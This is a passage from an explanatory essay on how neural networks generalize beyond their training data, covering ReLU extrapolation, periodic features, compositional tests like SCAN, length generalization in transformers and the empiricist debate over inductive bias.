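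Aguilar and colleagues show that this is a general problem. For any finite window of training data, infinitely many processes agree inside the window to within any chosen tolerance and differ by any amount outside it. They also calculate how well data from the window can tell two such processes apart. Let ε be the typical gap between the two inside the window (technically, the root mean square), σ the standard deviation of the noise in each measurement, and *n* the number of measurements. Then no method of choosing between them, cross-validation included, can guarantee a probability of being right higher than

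Φ(√*n* × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 at zero and rises towards 1.

For the two curves between 1 and 2, ε is about 0.19. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the limit is 68% for 100 measurements and 97% for 1,600. More data from the same window can therefore separate two known candidates that differ within it, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is uninformative once the difference stands out from the noise. But if two rules agree exactly inside the window, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50% however many measurements there are. This is the case for green and grue when the window is the years before 2100.

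This differs from the no-free-lunch problem, which disappears once a learner can assume that nearby cases are alike. A learner may predict very well inside the training range and still have no way to tell which rule is right beyond it. Data from just outside that range help. Aguilar and colleagues generated data from a sine wave and used cross-validation to choose among four types of formula, which gave the right type in 244 of 300 trials. When they instead scored the formulas on a thin strip beyond the training range, they got the right type every time. But the wider range is still finite, and other rules will agree inside it and diverge further out.

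A learner's predictions outside the range of its training data depend on what it assumes. Aguilar and colleagues fitted straight lines to noisy data from *x*², with *x* between 1 and 2, after taking logarithms. When they took logarithms of both *x* and *y*, which turns a power law into a straight line, the average error was 1.0% inside that range and 3.2% between 2 and 10. When they took the logarithm of *y* alone, which does the same for an exponential, the error was 3.2% inside the range and over 9,999% outside it. Someone who saw only the errors inside the range would have had little reason to expect such a large difference outside it.

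### What kind of bias is needed

These results rule out generalizing without any bias, which hardly any empiricist believes is possible. They don't show where the bias must come from, because the proofs concern only the relation between the data a learner receives and the conclusions it draws. A preference for short formulas counts as a bias just as much as knowledge of solid objects does.

A learner can also acquire a bias from earlier tasks, but it needs some bias to learn from those tasks too. At least one bias must therefore be unlearned, though it could be as general as a preference for simplicity. Data can also help to choose between biases. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a researcher picked the best of 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 held-out examples, then with 99% probability the chosen model's error on new cases from the same source would be within 3.4 percentage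 points of its error on those examples.

It is also unclear whether the bias must be specific to a domain. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite, thought that Hume had confused the claim that every induction needs some assumption with the claim that there is one assumption every induction needs. The first claim doesn't imply the second, nor does it imply that each domain needs its own assumption. The experiments with images, tables and number sequences suggest that a shared bias helps a lot with cases like those in the training data. Beyond such cases, the *x*² example shows that a general preference for smooth, short formulas may not be enough. A nativist can argue that domain-specific knowledge supplies what is missing, but that claim needs evidence about particular learners and domains.

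When nature determines the right answer, a learner's bias only has to favour rules close to the true one, and it need not be human-like. A learner benefits more from sharing people's biases when people determine the answer, such as what counts as a chair or which pattern the author of a puzzle had in mind, because those biases helped to produce the answer.

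## What do neural networks predict outside the range of their data?

Outside the range of its training data, a neural network's predictions depend on its inductive bias. Researchers understand this effect fairly precisely for one common kind of network, whose predictions soon follow a straight line.

### Why a ReLU network is made of straight pieces

The simple non-linear function in each layer of a network is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. With a single input *x*, a unit computes

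output = max(0, *wx* + *b*)

where *w* is a weight and *b* is an adjustable constant. On a graph, the output is zero on one side of the point *x* = −*b*/*w* and a sloping straight line on the other.

The next layer multiplies the outputs of many such units by weights and adds them up. A sum of bent lines is a bent line that bends where the units do. For example, max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) is the V-shaped function |*x*|. More layers can add bends but not curves, so the whole network is piecewise linear. It has a finite number of pieces, so in every direction there is a last bend, after which the prediction follows a straight line.

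Inside the training range, short straight pieces can approximate a curve closely. Halving the width of the pieces cuts the smallest possible error to a quarter. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks that could have up to twelve bends on the function *x*² between −3 and 3. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places. No data lay beyond 3, so nothing in training favored bends there.

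### How soon the straight line begins

The last bend could in principle be a long way from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the line begins early for networks with one hidden layer under idealized training. The network is infinitely wide, its weights start out random, and training proceeds in infinitely small steps. Choose any direction *v* from the origin and let *t* be the distance travelled along it. As *t* grows, a further step of length *h* changes the prediction *f* by an amount that approaches a fixed slope times *h*:

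*f*((*t* + *h*)*v*) − *f*(*tv*) → β × *h*

The slope β depends on the training data and the direction. The gap between the network's actual slope and β shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*.

The 1/*t* comes from the share of units that bend far out. In a very wide network, training hardly moves any single weight, so each unit's bend stays about where its random starting values put it. If those values all come from the same normal distribution, the share of units that bend further out than *t* in a given direction is about 1/(π*t*). That is 10% of the units beyond a distance of 3, 3% beyond 10 and 0.3% beyond 100, so fewer and fewer units can still change the slope.

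Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. Every fit had an *R*² above 0.99, where 1 means an exact line. Consistent with this, the networks extrapolated linear functions well but failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

A network needs the right training data to extrapolate even a linear rule. If it trains on *y* = *x* with only positive inputs, the data fit *y* = |*x*| equally well. Xu and colleagues proved that a network recovers a linear rule everywhere if it trains on enough examples covering every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some inputs were always positive or one input never changed. They compare such training data to a collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

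### A network trained on *x*² between −3 and 3

The slope of *x*² at the edge of this range, *x* = 3, is 6. If the network's last piece is tangent to the curve there, its prediction beyond the edge is 9 + 6(*x* − 3). At *x* = 10 this gives 51, while *x*² is 100. The prediction falls short by (*x* − 3)², which is 49 at *x* = 10 and 9,409 at *x* = 100. A real network usually does slightly worse, because its last piece cuts across the curve at a slope a little below 6.

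Networks with other kinds of unit fail differently. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, on the same data, and its predictions flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. They also tested GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side, but 34 of the trained network's 64 units were active towards the right and 30 towards the left, so its predictions grew along a nearly straight line in both directions. At *x* = 200 the network predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

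The same account predicts that a ReLU network will extrapolate correctly only if it can represent the target function and the training data include all of the function's bends. If the target is |*x*| and the training range includes the bend at zero, the network extrapolates with essentially no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth also consists of straight pieces, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly, but a network trained on three of the teeth won't reproduce the other 47.

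Not every network extrapolates along a straight line. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets, in which the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the best single prediction possible without seeing the input. Many networks have normalization layers, which keep the activity inside the network within bounds, and classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Rocha and colleagues therefore restrict their claim about growing errors to networks without such bounds. Transformers normally include normalization, so their remark that the GELU result applies directly to transformers is doubtful.

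### The sine wave and periodic features

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on one period of the sine function, from −π to π, and tested it on the next, from π to 3π. The network had five hidden layers of tanh units, which level off at both ends like sigmoid units. The test error is the average miss as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%. They then repeated the test with sin *x* and cos *x* as inputs instead of *x*. They also tried two pretrained models without changing their weights: TabPFN, which was trained on many earlier datasets to fit new tables, and TimesFM, which forecasts time series.

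| Model | Error in the next period, given *x* | Error given sin *x* and cos *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

The network trained from scratch had an error of 0.3% inside the training range with either kind of input. The periodic inputs help outside it because the network no longer has to extrapolate. For example, 7 is outside the training range, but its sine and cosine are the same as those of 0.72, which is inside it.

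The sine result is less impressive than it looks because one of the new inputs is already the answer. A harder test used several inputs, each with a periodic effect. Outside the training range, the error was 0.008 with features of the right frequency, 0.258 with a frequency 10% too low, and 0.554 with no periodic features. Inside the range, the wrong frequency did slightly better than the right one (0.004 against 0.008), so the errors there again did not reveal the failure outside it.

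In experiments by Aguilar and colleagues, training did not reliably find the period of a repeating pattern, even when the network could represent it. The correct label in each sequence depended only on position, and the labels repeated after a fixed number of positions. When the exact period was built into the network's position encoding, average error beyond the trained length stayed below 0.22%. With every other encoding they tried, including ones with adjustable frequencies that could have matched the period, average error was between about 5.5% and 99%.

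TimesFM did fairly well even without the periodic inputs, which suggests that pretraining had given it a useful bias. To see what the bias was, the researchers gave it data from a polynomial instead:

*x* − *x*³/3! + *x*⁵/5! − *x*⁷/7! + *x*⁹/9!

Between −π and π, the polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine. At 3π, where the sine is back at zero, the polynomial has reached about 796. TimesFM still continued the data as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% measured against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. This is reasonable for a forecasting model, since few real series that look like waves are ninth-degree polynomials. But it means the 8.9% reflects a preference for waves more than an ability to work out the rule from the data.

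Features don't always bring new inputs within the range of the training data. When the researchers gave TabPFN the logarithms from their *x*² test, the new inputs were still larger than any in the training data. TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of values in the training data, and its error beyond the training range was 85.4%, compared with 3.2% for a straight line fitted to the same logarithms.

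Aguilar and colleagues got a similar result with real planets. They trained models on 1,881 planets close to their stars and predicted the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. A neural network given each orbit's size and star's mass had an error of 79.0%. Given the logarithms of both, it still had an error of 60.9%, while a straight-line fit had an error of 3.8% and recovered Kepler's third law almost exactly. The right features therefore aren't enough if the model doesn't continue in a straight line when it should.

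### Why the answers look normal far from the data

A ReLU network trained on *x*² computes its answers for 2.99 and 10 in the same way, by multiplying the input by a slope and adding a constant. Rocha and colleagues conclude that this is why it answers unfamiliar input "with the same fluency it shows on familiar input." No step compares the new input with the training data.

A formula that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published in 2020 shows how the training examples determine the answer to any input, however distant. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended it to the training methods people use in practice, which adjust the weights on small random batches of examples. Their proofs assume smooth networks and so exclude ReLU. Roughly,

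answer at *x* = answer before training + sum over all steps and examples of (correction at *xₙ* × *K*(*x*, *xₙ*))

Here *xₙ* is a training example, and the correction is larger when the network's answer at *xₙ* was further off. *K* measures how much the weight changes that alter the answer at *xₙ* also alter the answer at *x*.

*K* measures how strongly training on an example at *xₙ* changes the answer at *x*, and it does not always shrink as *x* gets farther from *xₙ*. In the simplest model, answer = *w* × *x*, *K* equals *x* × *xₙ*, so training on an example at 2 changes the answer at 10 five times as much as it changes the answer at 2.

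Part of a model's answer can also depend on weights that training never changed. Suppose a model has two inputs and the second was zero in every training example. The weight on the second input stays at its random starting value, so the model's answer to a later case with a non-zero second input is partly random. Guo and colleagues make the more general point that training can correct a model only in directions present in the training examples.

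Training several networks and checking whether they agree does not always reveal bad answers. Several ReLU networks trained on *x*² would all continue with a slope near 6, so they would agree on something near 50 at *x* = 10, where the correct value is 100. Rocha and colleagues tested groups of networks on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from a centre. For a model that had recovered the exact rule, the training data determined the answer at 56.3% of the distant test points. The groups of networks were confidently wrong at those points.

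### Algorithmic alignment

Some networks extrapolate rules that are far from linear. Xu and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which work on points (nodes) joined by links (edges), such as towns joined by roads. Each node holds numbers and repeatedly updates them using its neighbours' numbers. A small ReLU network processes each neighbour's numbers, and the node usually adds up the results.

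Suppose the task is to find the shortest route from one town to every other. A standard method, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, repeats this step for each town *u*:

distance to *u* = minimum over neighbours *v* of (distance to *v* + length of the road from *v* to *u*)

If one neighbour of *u* is 5 km from the start with a 3 km road to *u*, and the other is 4 km from the start with a 6 km road, the shortest distance to *u* is the smaller of 8 and 10 km. Taking the minimum makes this rule nonlinear. But if the designer makes each node take the minimum of its neighbours' results, the small ReLU network inside only has to learn addition, which is linear, so it can continue the rule correctly beyond the training range. If the node adds up the results instead, the small network has to compute the minimum itself, which it can do only approximately and only near its training data.

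Xu and colleagues call this linear algorithmic alignment, meaning that the architecture or the inputs supply the non-linear steps of a rule and the network learns the linear ones. Both designs did well on graphs like those in training, but the one with the minimum built in did much better on graphs with new sizes, shapes and road lengths. The training graphs still had to be varied, and errors rose when those graphs had very few or very many links.

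The same idea can be applied to the inputs. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict how objects move under one another's gravity, and the networks did poorly on masses and distances outside the training range. They then gave the networks a new input for each pair of objects: one object's mass times the displacement between them, divided by the cube of the distance. This added no information, since the networks already had the masses and positions, but it made the rest of the calculation linear, and extrapolation improved.

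Alignment explains some successes of neural networks, but it also means that the designer deserves part of the credit. Rocha and colleagues argue that every known remedy of this type depends on a person who knows the structure of the answer, and that this limits what larger networks and more data can achieve alone. This dependence is a problem for empiricism only if the supplied structure is specific to a domain. Taking a minimum is useful in many kinds of problem, so it would pass Buckner's test for a general-purpose bias, while the inverse-cube term is close to a statement of Newton's law of gravity. Xu and colleagues suggest that networks could also learn useful non-linear steps from experience, by pretraining on broad unlabelled data, but they didn't test this.

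### How far smoothness can take a learner

*Into the danger zone* requires only that the rule belong to a very smooth class of functions, called holomorphic, so the designer doesn't need to know the rule itself. A holomorphic function has a derivative at every point in some region of the complex plane. Its values on any short interval in that region determine its values throughout the region, which is why extrapolation is possible. The function |*x*| isn't holomorphic, because it has a sharp bend at zero.

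How far a polynomial fit can extrapolate depends on the size of the ellipse that can be drawn around the training interval in the complex plane without reaching a point where the function breaks down. For example, 1/(1 + *x*²) is smooth for every real number, but it involves a division by zero at the imaginary number *i*. If the training data lie between −1 and 1, the largest ellipse that avoids *i* ends at about 1.41 on the real line. Polynomials of increasing degree, fitted to these data, approach the right answer up to 1.41 but not beyond it.

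At *x* = 1.2, each degree added to the polynomial eventually cuts the bound on its error by about a quarter, but also nearly doubles the bound on how much errors in the data can be amplified. Stable extrapolation limits this amplification, but improves more slowly.

The main theorems concern functions of many inputs, each between −1 and 1 in training. Let *r* be the distance that the ellipse for a given input reaches beyond 1, and combine these distances into one number *R*:

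1/*R* = 1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + 1/*r*₃ + …

If every input can lie anywhere between −ω and ω, the error can still fall at the same rate as inside the training range, provided ω is small enough. The table gives the largest such ω, calculated from the paper's formula, for two rates at which the error might fall as the number of examples *m* grows, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| *R* | Error falls like 1/√*m* | Error falls like 1/*m* |
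|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 5.07 | 2.44 |

An *R* of 1 could describe one input whose ellipse reaches to 2, or ten inputs whose ellipses each reach to 11. The guarantee then covers only 3 to 6% more than the training range. It extends much further for very smooth functions, and if the function is smoother in each successive input, the permitted range can grow without limit along the sequence. The paper calls this a "blessing of high dimensionality". But the theorem also limits how large the function can be over the whole region, so the inputs that can safely go furthest beyond the training range, those with enormous ellipses, have little effect on the function within it.

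This result is still stronger than the usual guarantees, which add a penalty for the difference between the training and test distributions that more data can't remove. It also counts against the claim by Rocha and colleagues that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its structure matches the process that generated the data. A polynomial doesn't share the structure of 1/(1 + *x*²), but it can approximate the function as closely as one likes at 1.2. Their claim is more plausible for a learner that has to predict accurately at any distance from the training data.

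The guarantees don't apply to the networks that people normally train. The function *x*² is holomorphic everywhere, so the theory sets no limit on how far it can be extrapolated, but a ReLU network trained on it between −3 and 3 gives about 51 at *x* = 10, where the correct value is 100. The theorems concern tanh networks that the authors designed to imitate polynomials, with the hidden-layer weights restricted to certain values. The polynomial method behind the theorems requires solving a separate fitting problem for every candidate set of terms, which the authors concede is generally impractical. They did find some encouraging signs with more standard networks. On a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and on simulated fluid flow, the error outside the training distribution kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than the error inside it.

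A fixed polynomial can still fail badly a short distance outside the range it was fitted to. Aguilar and colleagues fitted a polynomial with few terms to one period of the sine, which is also holomorphic everywhere. The polynomial's error was 0.0% inside that period and more than 9,999% in the next.

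## Can networks recombine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways?

Hume's golden mountain differs from a point beyond the end of a curve because only the combination of its parts is unfamiliar. Researchers call the ability to handle such cases compositional generalization. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack it because they only associate things that occur together. Small networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks offer the cleanest test, because the experimenter knows exactly which combinations each network was trained on.

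### The SCAN test

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times:

LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions. These networks read a command one word at a time, updating an internal state, and then produce the actions one by one. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs and split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

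| Split | Commands in training | Best score on the other commands |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 80% | 99.8% |
| Length | All those needing up to 22 actions | 20.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | "Turn left" on its own, and all commands without it | 90.3% |
| New verb, "jump" | "Jump" on its own, and all commands without it | 1.2% |

The networks could recombine parts to some extent. On the random split, a network trained on only 4% of the commands, about 840, got 93% of the rest right. But these test commands closely resembled the training commands. Even a training set with only 2% of the commands contained every phrase that appeared on either side of an "and" or "after" in the test set.

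In the length split, the networks had to carry out commands like "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions. Their training data had included all the words and the ways they modify one another. The networks' errors came partly from stopping too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

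The two new-verb splits had such different results because of what else was in the training data. The action LTURN also occurs in commands like "walk left", so the networks learned how it fits into longer sequences. JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". Inside the network, the code for "run" was close to the codes for "look" and "walk", while the code for "jump" was not close to that of any other command. Even in the successful "turn left" split, one network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

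The "jump" split may not be a fair test. If "jump" always appears alone in training, the data fit the intended rule and a rule that "jump" never combines with other words equally well. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure to biases in the training set, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization. Lake and Baroni anticipated part of this objection by adding some combined "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining commands right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network could learn the pattern, but it needed dozens of examples. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would need none, though they didn't test people.

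Later networks have improved on these scores. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better on SCAN, though their errors were unsystematic, and an architecture that processes syntax and meaning separately improved the results substantially. Lake and Baroni suggested training a network on many environments with similar rules, and a network trained this way, through meta-learning, later passed SCAN-type tests.

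### Longer inputs and short programs

SCAN's length split tests length generalization, the ability to handle longer inputs or outputs than any in training. Most later work on length generalization concerns transformers. In each layer of a transformer, every position in the text gathers information from earlier positions that meet some condition, and the layer then processes the result separately at each position. The number of layers is fixed, so a single pass can't run a loop whose number of steps grows with the input.

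Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used these facts to predict which rules a transformer will extend. They wrote programs in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer layer can do. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to extend a rule to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program carries out the rule at every length and the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them. They trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks.

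| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect up to length 150 after training up to 60 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median of 50% right at length 60 after training up to only 10 |
| Copying a list without repeats | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sorting | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
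| Copying a list of two symbols | No | Failure |
| Adding decimal numbers | No | No better than chance with 5 extra symbols |
| Deciding whether the number of 1s is even (parity) | No | No better than chance with 5 extra symbols |

The two copying tasks show why the available operations matter. If no symbol repeats, the network can copy the list by finding the last symbol it wrote in the original and writing the one after it. In the list "a b a a", the symbol "a" is followed once by "b" and once by another "a", so the network has to keep track of its exact position. That requires arithmetic on positions, which is hard for a transformer to learn in a way that works at every length.

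The conjecture also suggested how to make the hard tasks easier. In ordinary addition the carry moves from right to left, but the network writes from left to right. Zhou and colleagues reversed the answer and labelled the digits, so that 54 + 37 = 91 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7 = b1 a9". On sums with the longest possible chains of carries, such as 381 + 619, most networks that had trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers perfectly. For parity, the network wrote down a running "even" or "odd" after each 1, which turned one long calculation into many short ones. These successes were partly due to the formats the researchers designed, just as the graph networks' success was partly due to having the minimum built in.

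Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length *n*, the learner picks a transformer that is right on every input up to length *n*/2 and is nearly as simple as possible. If a single procedure that uses positions only in certain restricted ways solves the task at every length, then for all large enough *n*, the chosen transformer is also right on every input up to length *n*. The proof works because the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many procedures to choose from. Each wrong procedure fails at some length, so long enough training inputs rule them all out.

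Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks have no such procedure. Imagine splitting an input of 2*N* symbols between two people, Alice and Bob. If the task has such a procedure, Alice can tell Bob all he needs to know about her half in

*C* × log *N* bits

where *C* doesn't depend on *N*. To check whether his half is identical to hers, Bob needs her whole half, which takes *N* bits if there are two symbols. For a million symbols, log₂ *N* is only about 20. The same reasoning rules out copying arbitrary lists and adding numbers of any length.

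They tested the theory on 17 sets of strings that a simple machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. They found programs for 13 of these sets and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols also worked on strings of 101 to 150 symbols for the 13 sets, but failed on the other four. The match is impressive, though they chose each model's settings partly by its performance on strings of up to about 100 symbols.

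One of the four failures involves a very simple rule: the last symbol other than "e" must be "b". Recurrent networks did well on all 17 sets, presumably because they can keep the last relevant symbol in their running state. A rule's length depends on the language it is written in, as Goodman's "grue" showed, and here the network's architecture acts as the language. A general-purpose preference for simple rules can therefore favour different rules in different networks.

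The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls this framework the most predictive account of length generalization so far, but reports that no method can calculate the required length for every program. Real transformers often generalize to longer inputs after training on quite short ones, and the theory doesn't yet explain this.

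### Chaining two facts

Recombination can also mean drawing conclusions from separate facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied two-step conclusions, such as inferring that Barack's wife was born in 1964 from the facts that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. They invented 2,000 people and things, each with 20 random facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on many two-step conclusions, all drawn from 95% of the facts, so it saw the other 5% only as individual facts.

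After about 14,000 steps, the network had fitted its training data but got at most 9.2% of the unseen conclusions from the 95% right. After about 50 times as many steps, it got nearly all of them right. Researchers call such late generalization "grokking". On conclusions from the 5%, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. They found a two-stage circuit in which the lower layers look up the first fact and produce the linking item, such as Michelle, and the upper layers then look up the second fact. The network therefore needs a copy of the second fact in its upper layers, but nothing in training pushed it to store one there for facts it had seen only on their own.

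The circuit also explains the late improvement. In one of Wang and colleagues' main runs, memorising everything takes about 314,000 stored items, while the circuit takes at most 80,000, which is two copies of each fact. Training penalises large weights, which gradually favours the circuit because it stores less. The ratio of conclusions to single facts determined how fast the improvement came. Adding more people and facts at the same ratio made no difference, and neither more data nor larger networks helped with the 5%.

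The network did much better at comparing two people's ages, and it could compare people whose ages it had seen only as single facts, never in comparisons. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once and the network needs to store each fact only once. In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left some people's ages out of the training data and gave only comparisons with others. The network worked out most of the missing ages and got 99.3% of the test questions right.

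If chaining is hard because it requires two copies, a network that uses the same weights in its lower and upper layers should do better. Wang and colleagues trained such a network, and it learned to draw conclusions from the 5%, though much more slowly than from the rest. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) also reports that transformers handle inputs longer than those in training better when they reuse their layers for as many steps as a problem needs. Reusing layers is a bias that could help in any domain, so a moderate empiricist like Buckner can accept it.

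### Does scale produce recombination?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied ordinary feedforward networks with no special mechanism for combining parts. They defined families of tasks, where each task mixes a few building blocks from a fixed set. With 16 blocks, at most three per task and six possible strengths for each block, there can be about 125,000 tasks. Each block was a table of weights, and the trained network had to reproduce the output of a small network whose weights were the sum of the chosen tables, each multiplied by its strength.

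They kept some tasks out of training and tested the network on these. It did better as the number of training tasks grew, and the number it needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks also did better, given enough data, although they have more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate the whole family to within an error ε with a number of units proportional to

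1/√ε + *M*

where *M* is the number of blocks. Memorising every task takes a number that grows exponentially with the number of blocks per task. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, and the experiments suggest that training tends to find it.

The network received descriptions of the tasks in six forms, including verbal instructions and examples of inputs with their outputs. Its predictions for new combinations were accurate for all six forms, with an *R*² between 0.95 and 1. A simple linear formula could also identify the chosen blocks from the network's internal activity, even when the network had received only examples. The same kind of formula could recover nothing from the examples themselves, so the network had evidently computed which blocks were chosen.

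Success required a training set in which every block appeared and no group of blocks appeared only apart from the others. "Jump" in SCAN violates the second condition because it never appeared with another word. The blocks are also added together, and none operates on another's result, so the task is more like comparing two ages than chaining two facts. This may be why scale was enough here but not for Wang and colleagues.

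### Writing programs unlike those in training

In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) trained small transformers to write programs. Each program is a formula with one input and at most six operations, such as sin(*x*) + *x* × *x*. Given 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs, a model had to write a formula that reproduced them all. The researchers listed about 7 million such programs and trained each model on a million of them.

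Because they had the full list, they could measure how far each test program was from the nearest training program, first by behaviour (the shape of the program's graph) and then by syntax (the way its operations fit together). In each case they trained on the 80% of programs closest to the centre and tested inside and outside that region. When they split the programs by behaviour, the model solved 13.1% of the problems in both regions. When they split them by syntax, it solved 18.8% inside the training region and 13.0% outside it, a relative drop of about 30%. Larger models did better in both regions, but the gap between the regions didn't close.

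In another experiment, the test problems came from the same list but with different probabilities. On average, the out-of-distribution problems that the models solved were closer to the training set than the ones they failed. On the most varied test set, where every problem had close neighbours in the training set, the solved and failed problems were about equally close. Voigt and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve and blend familiar solutions instead of composing new ones from first principles.

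That conclusion is plausible but goes further than the evidence. Unusual programs may be harder for any learner to work out, and the researchers didn't check this by training a model on the outer region and testing it there. The models also solved more than one in eight problems with unfamiliar syntax, which they can't have done by repeating a stored program. Their equal scores on familiar and new behaviour suggest that they can combine known operations to produce results they haven't seen.

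### What successful recombination has in common

For a network to recombine familiar parts correctly, each part must have appeared in training in a role similar to its role in the test. "Turn left" met this requirement through its action, but "jump" did not. The requirement is much weaker if the network stores knowledge in one place and uses it in every role, as in the age comparisons.

Variety in the training data matters more than volume. Zhou and colleagues saw no generalization on the counting task when all the training sequences had the same length. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount and diversity of training data for image networks separately and concluded that diversity drives recombination. Voigt and colleagues trained some models on a varied sample, and these solved about 19% of the problems in every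 test set. Models trained on varied behaviour alone solved 30.5% of problems of that kind but only about 10% of the others.

The number of parts may matter too. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a simulated robot that learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, training on a third of the possible commands. It succeeded on 85.1% of the new commands when there were 180 possible commands, and on 29% when there were 48. But the larger vocabulary also meant 60 training commands instead of 16, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more parts from the effect of more data. More data sometimes helps by itself. In *\*-CFQ* (2020), an earlier study of models that translate questions into a formal language, new combinations stayed difficult at every training size, but errors kept falling as the data grew.

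Recombination also requires a solution that the network can represent compactly. A person who knows the rule for addition can make the solution more compact by relabelling the digits of a sum, but this helps with little else. Sharing weights between layers is a much more general method. These experiments support the empiricist claim that general-purpose learning can produce recombination, but they also show that whether it does depends largely on the architecture and the choice of examples.

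### From toy tasks to large language models

Small experiments can refute general claims. The networks in Redhardt and colleagues' study handled new combinations without built-in symbols, and the chaining experiment shows that more data of the same kind doesn't always help. Drawing conclusions about large language models is harder, partly because nobody outside the companies that train them knows exactly what their training text contains. A large model has been trained on thousands of verbs in many combinations, so it may easily handle a new verb where a network trained only on SCAN fails. Voigt and colleagues suspect that high scores on coding tests often reflect how close the problems are to examples in the training text, but they measured that distance only for their own small models.

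Large models can also write out intermediate steps. A transformer that can't chain two facts in one pass could write down "Michelle" first and then look up her year of birth. That takes a single lookup, which Wang and colleagues' network had learned to do for every fact. Voigt and colleagues didn't let their models reason in steps, which they name as a limitation. Huang and colleagues' theorem covers transformers that are trained from scratch on a single task and either mark positions in one standard way or don't mark them at all.

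Success on a toy language is also limited evidence, because its designer has already divided it into parts with fixed meanings. In SCAN, "twice" always does the same thing to whatever comes before it. Lake and Baroni point out that human language has many patterns that such algebraic rules don't easily explain. A model of ordinary language has to learn what the parts are and when the usual rule for combining them doesn't apply, and SCAN doesn't test either ability.

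## Does more varied training data close the gap in vision and physics?

When a network fails outside its training data, a natural empiricist response is to widen the data until few cases fall outside it. Hasson and colleagues think brains succeed this way, and AI companies have followed the same strategy by training networks on hundreds of millions of images from the web. To find out whether broader data gives a network better concepts or only makes more cases familiar, researchers have to control what the data contain.

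### How researchers measure robustness to changed images

ImageNet, for years the standard training set for image networks, contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Several test sets show the same kinds of object in different ways. ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R of paintings and other artistic renditions, and ObjectNet of objects at varied angles against random backgrounds. For ImageNetV2, researchers tried to repeat the original collection procedure, yet most ImageNet-trained networks scored about 12 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set.

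Networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the changed images too, so a high score on sketches may only mean that the network is good at recognizing objects in general. The usual measure corrects for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − accuracy predicted from the ImageNet score

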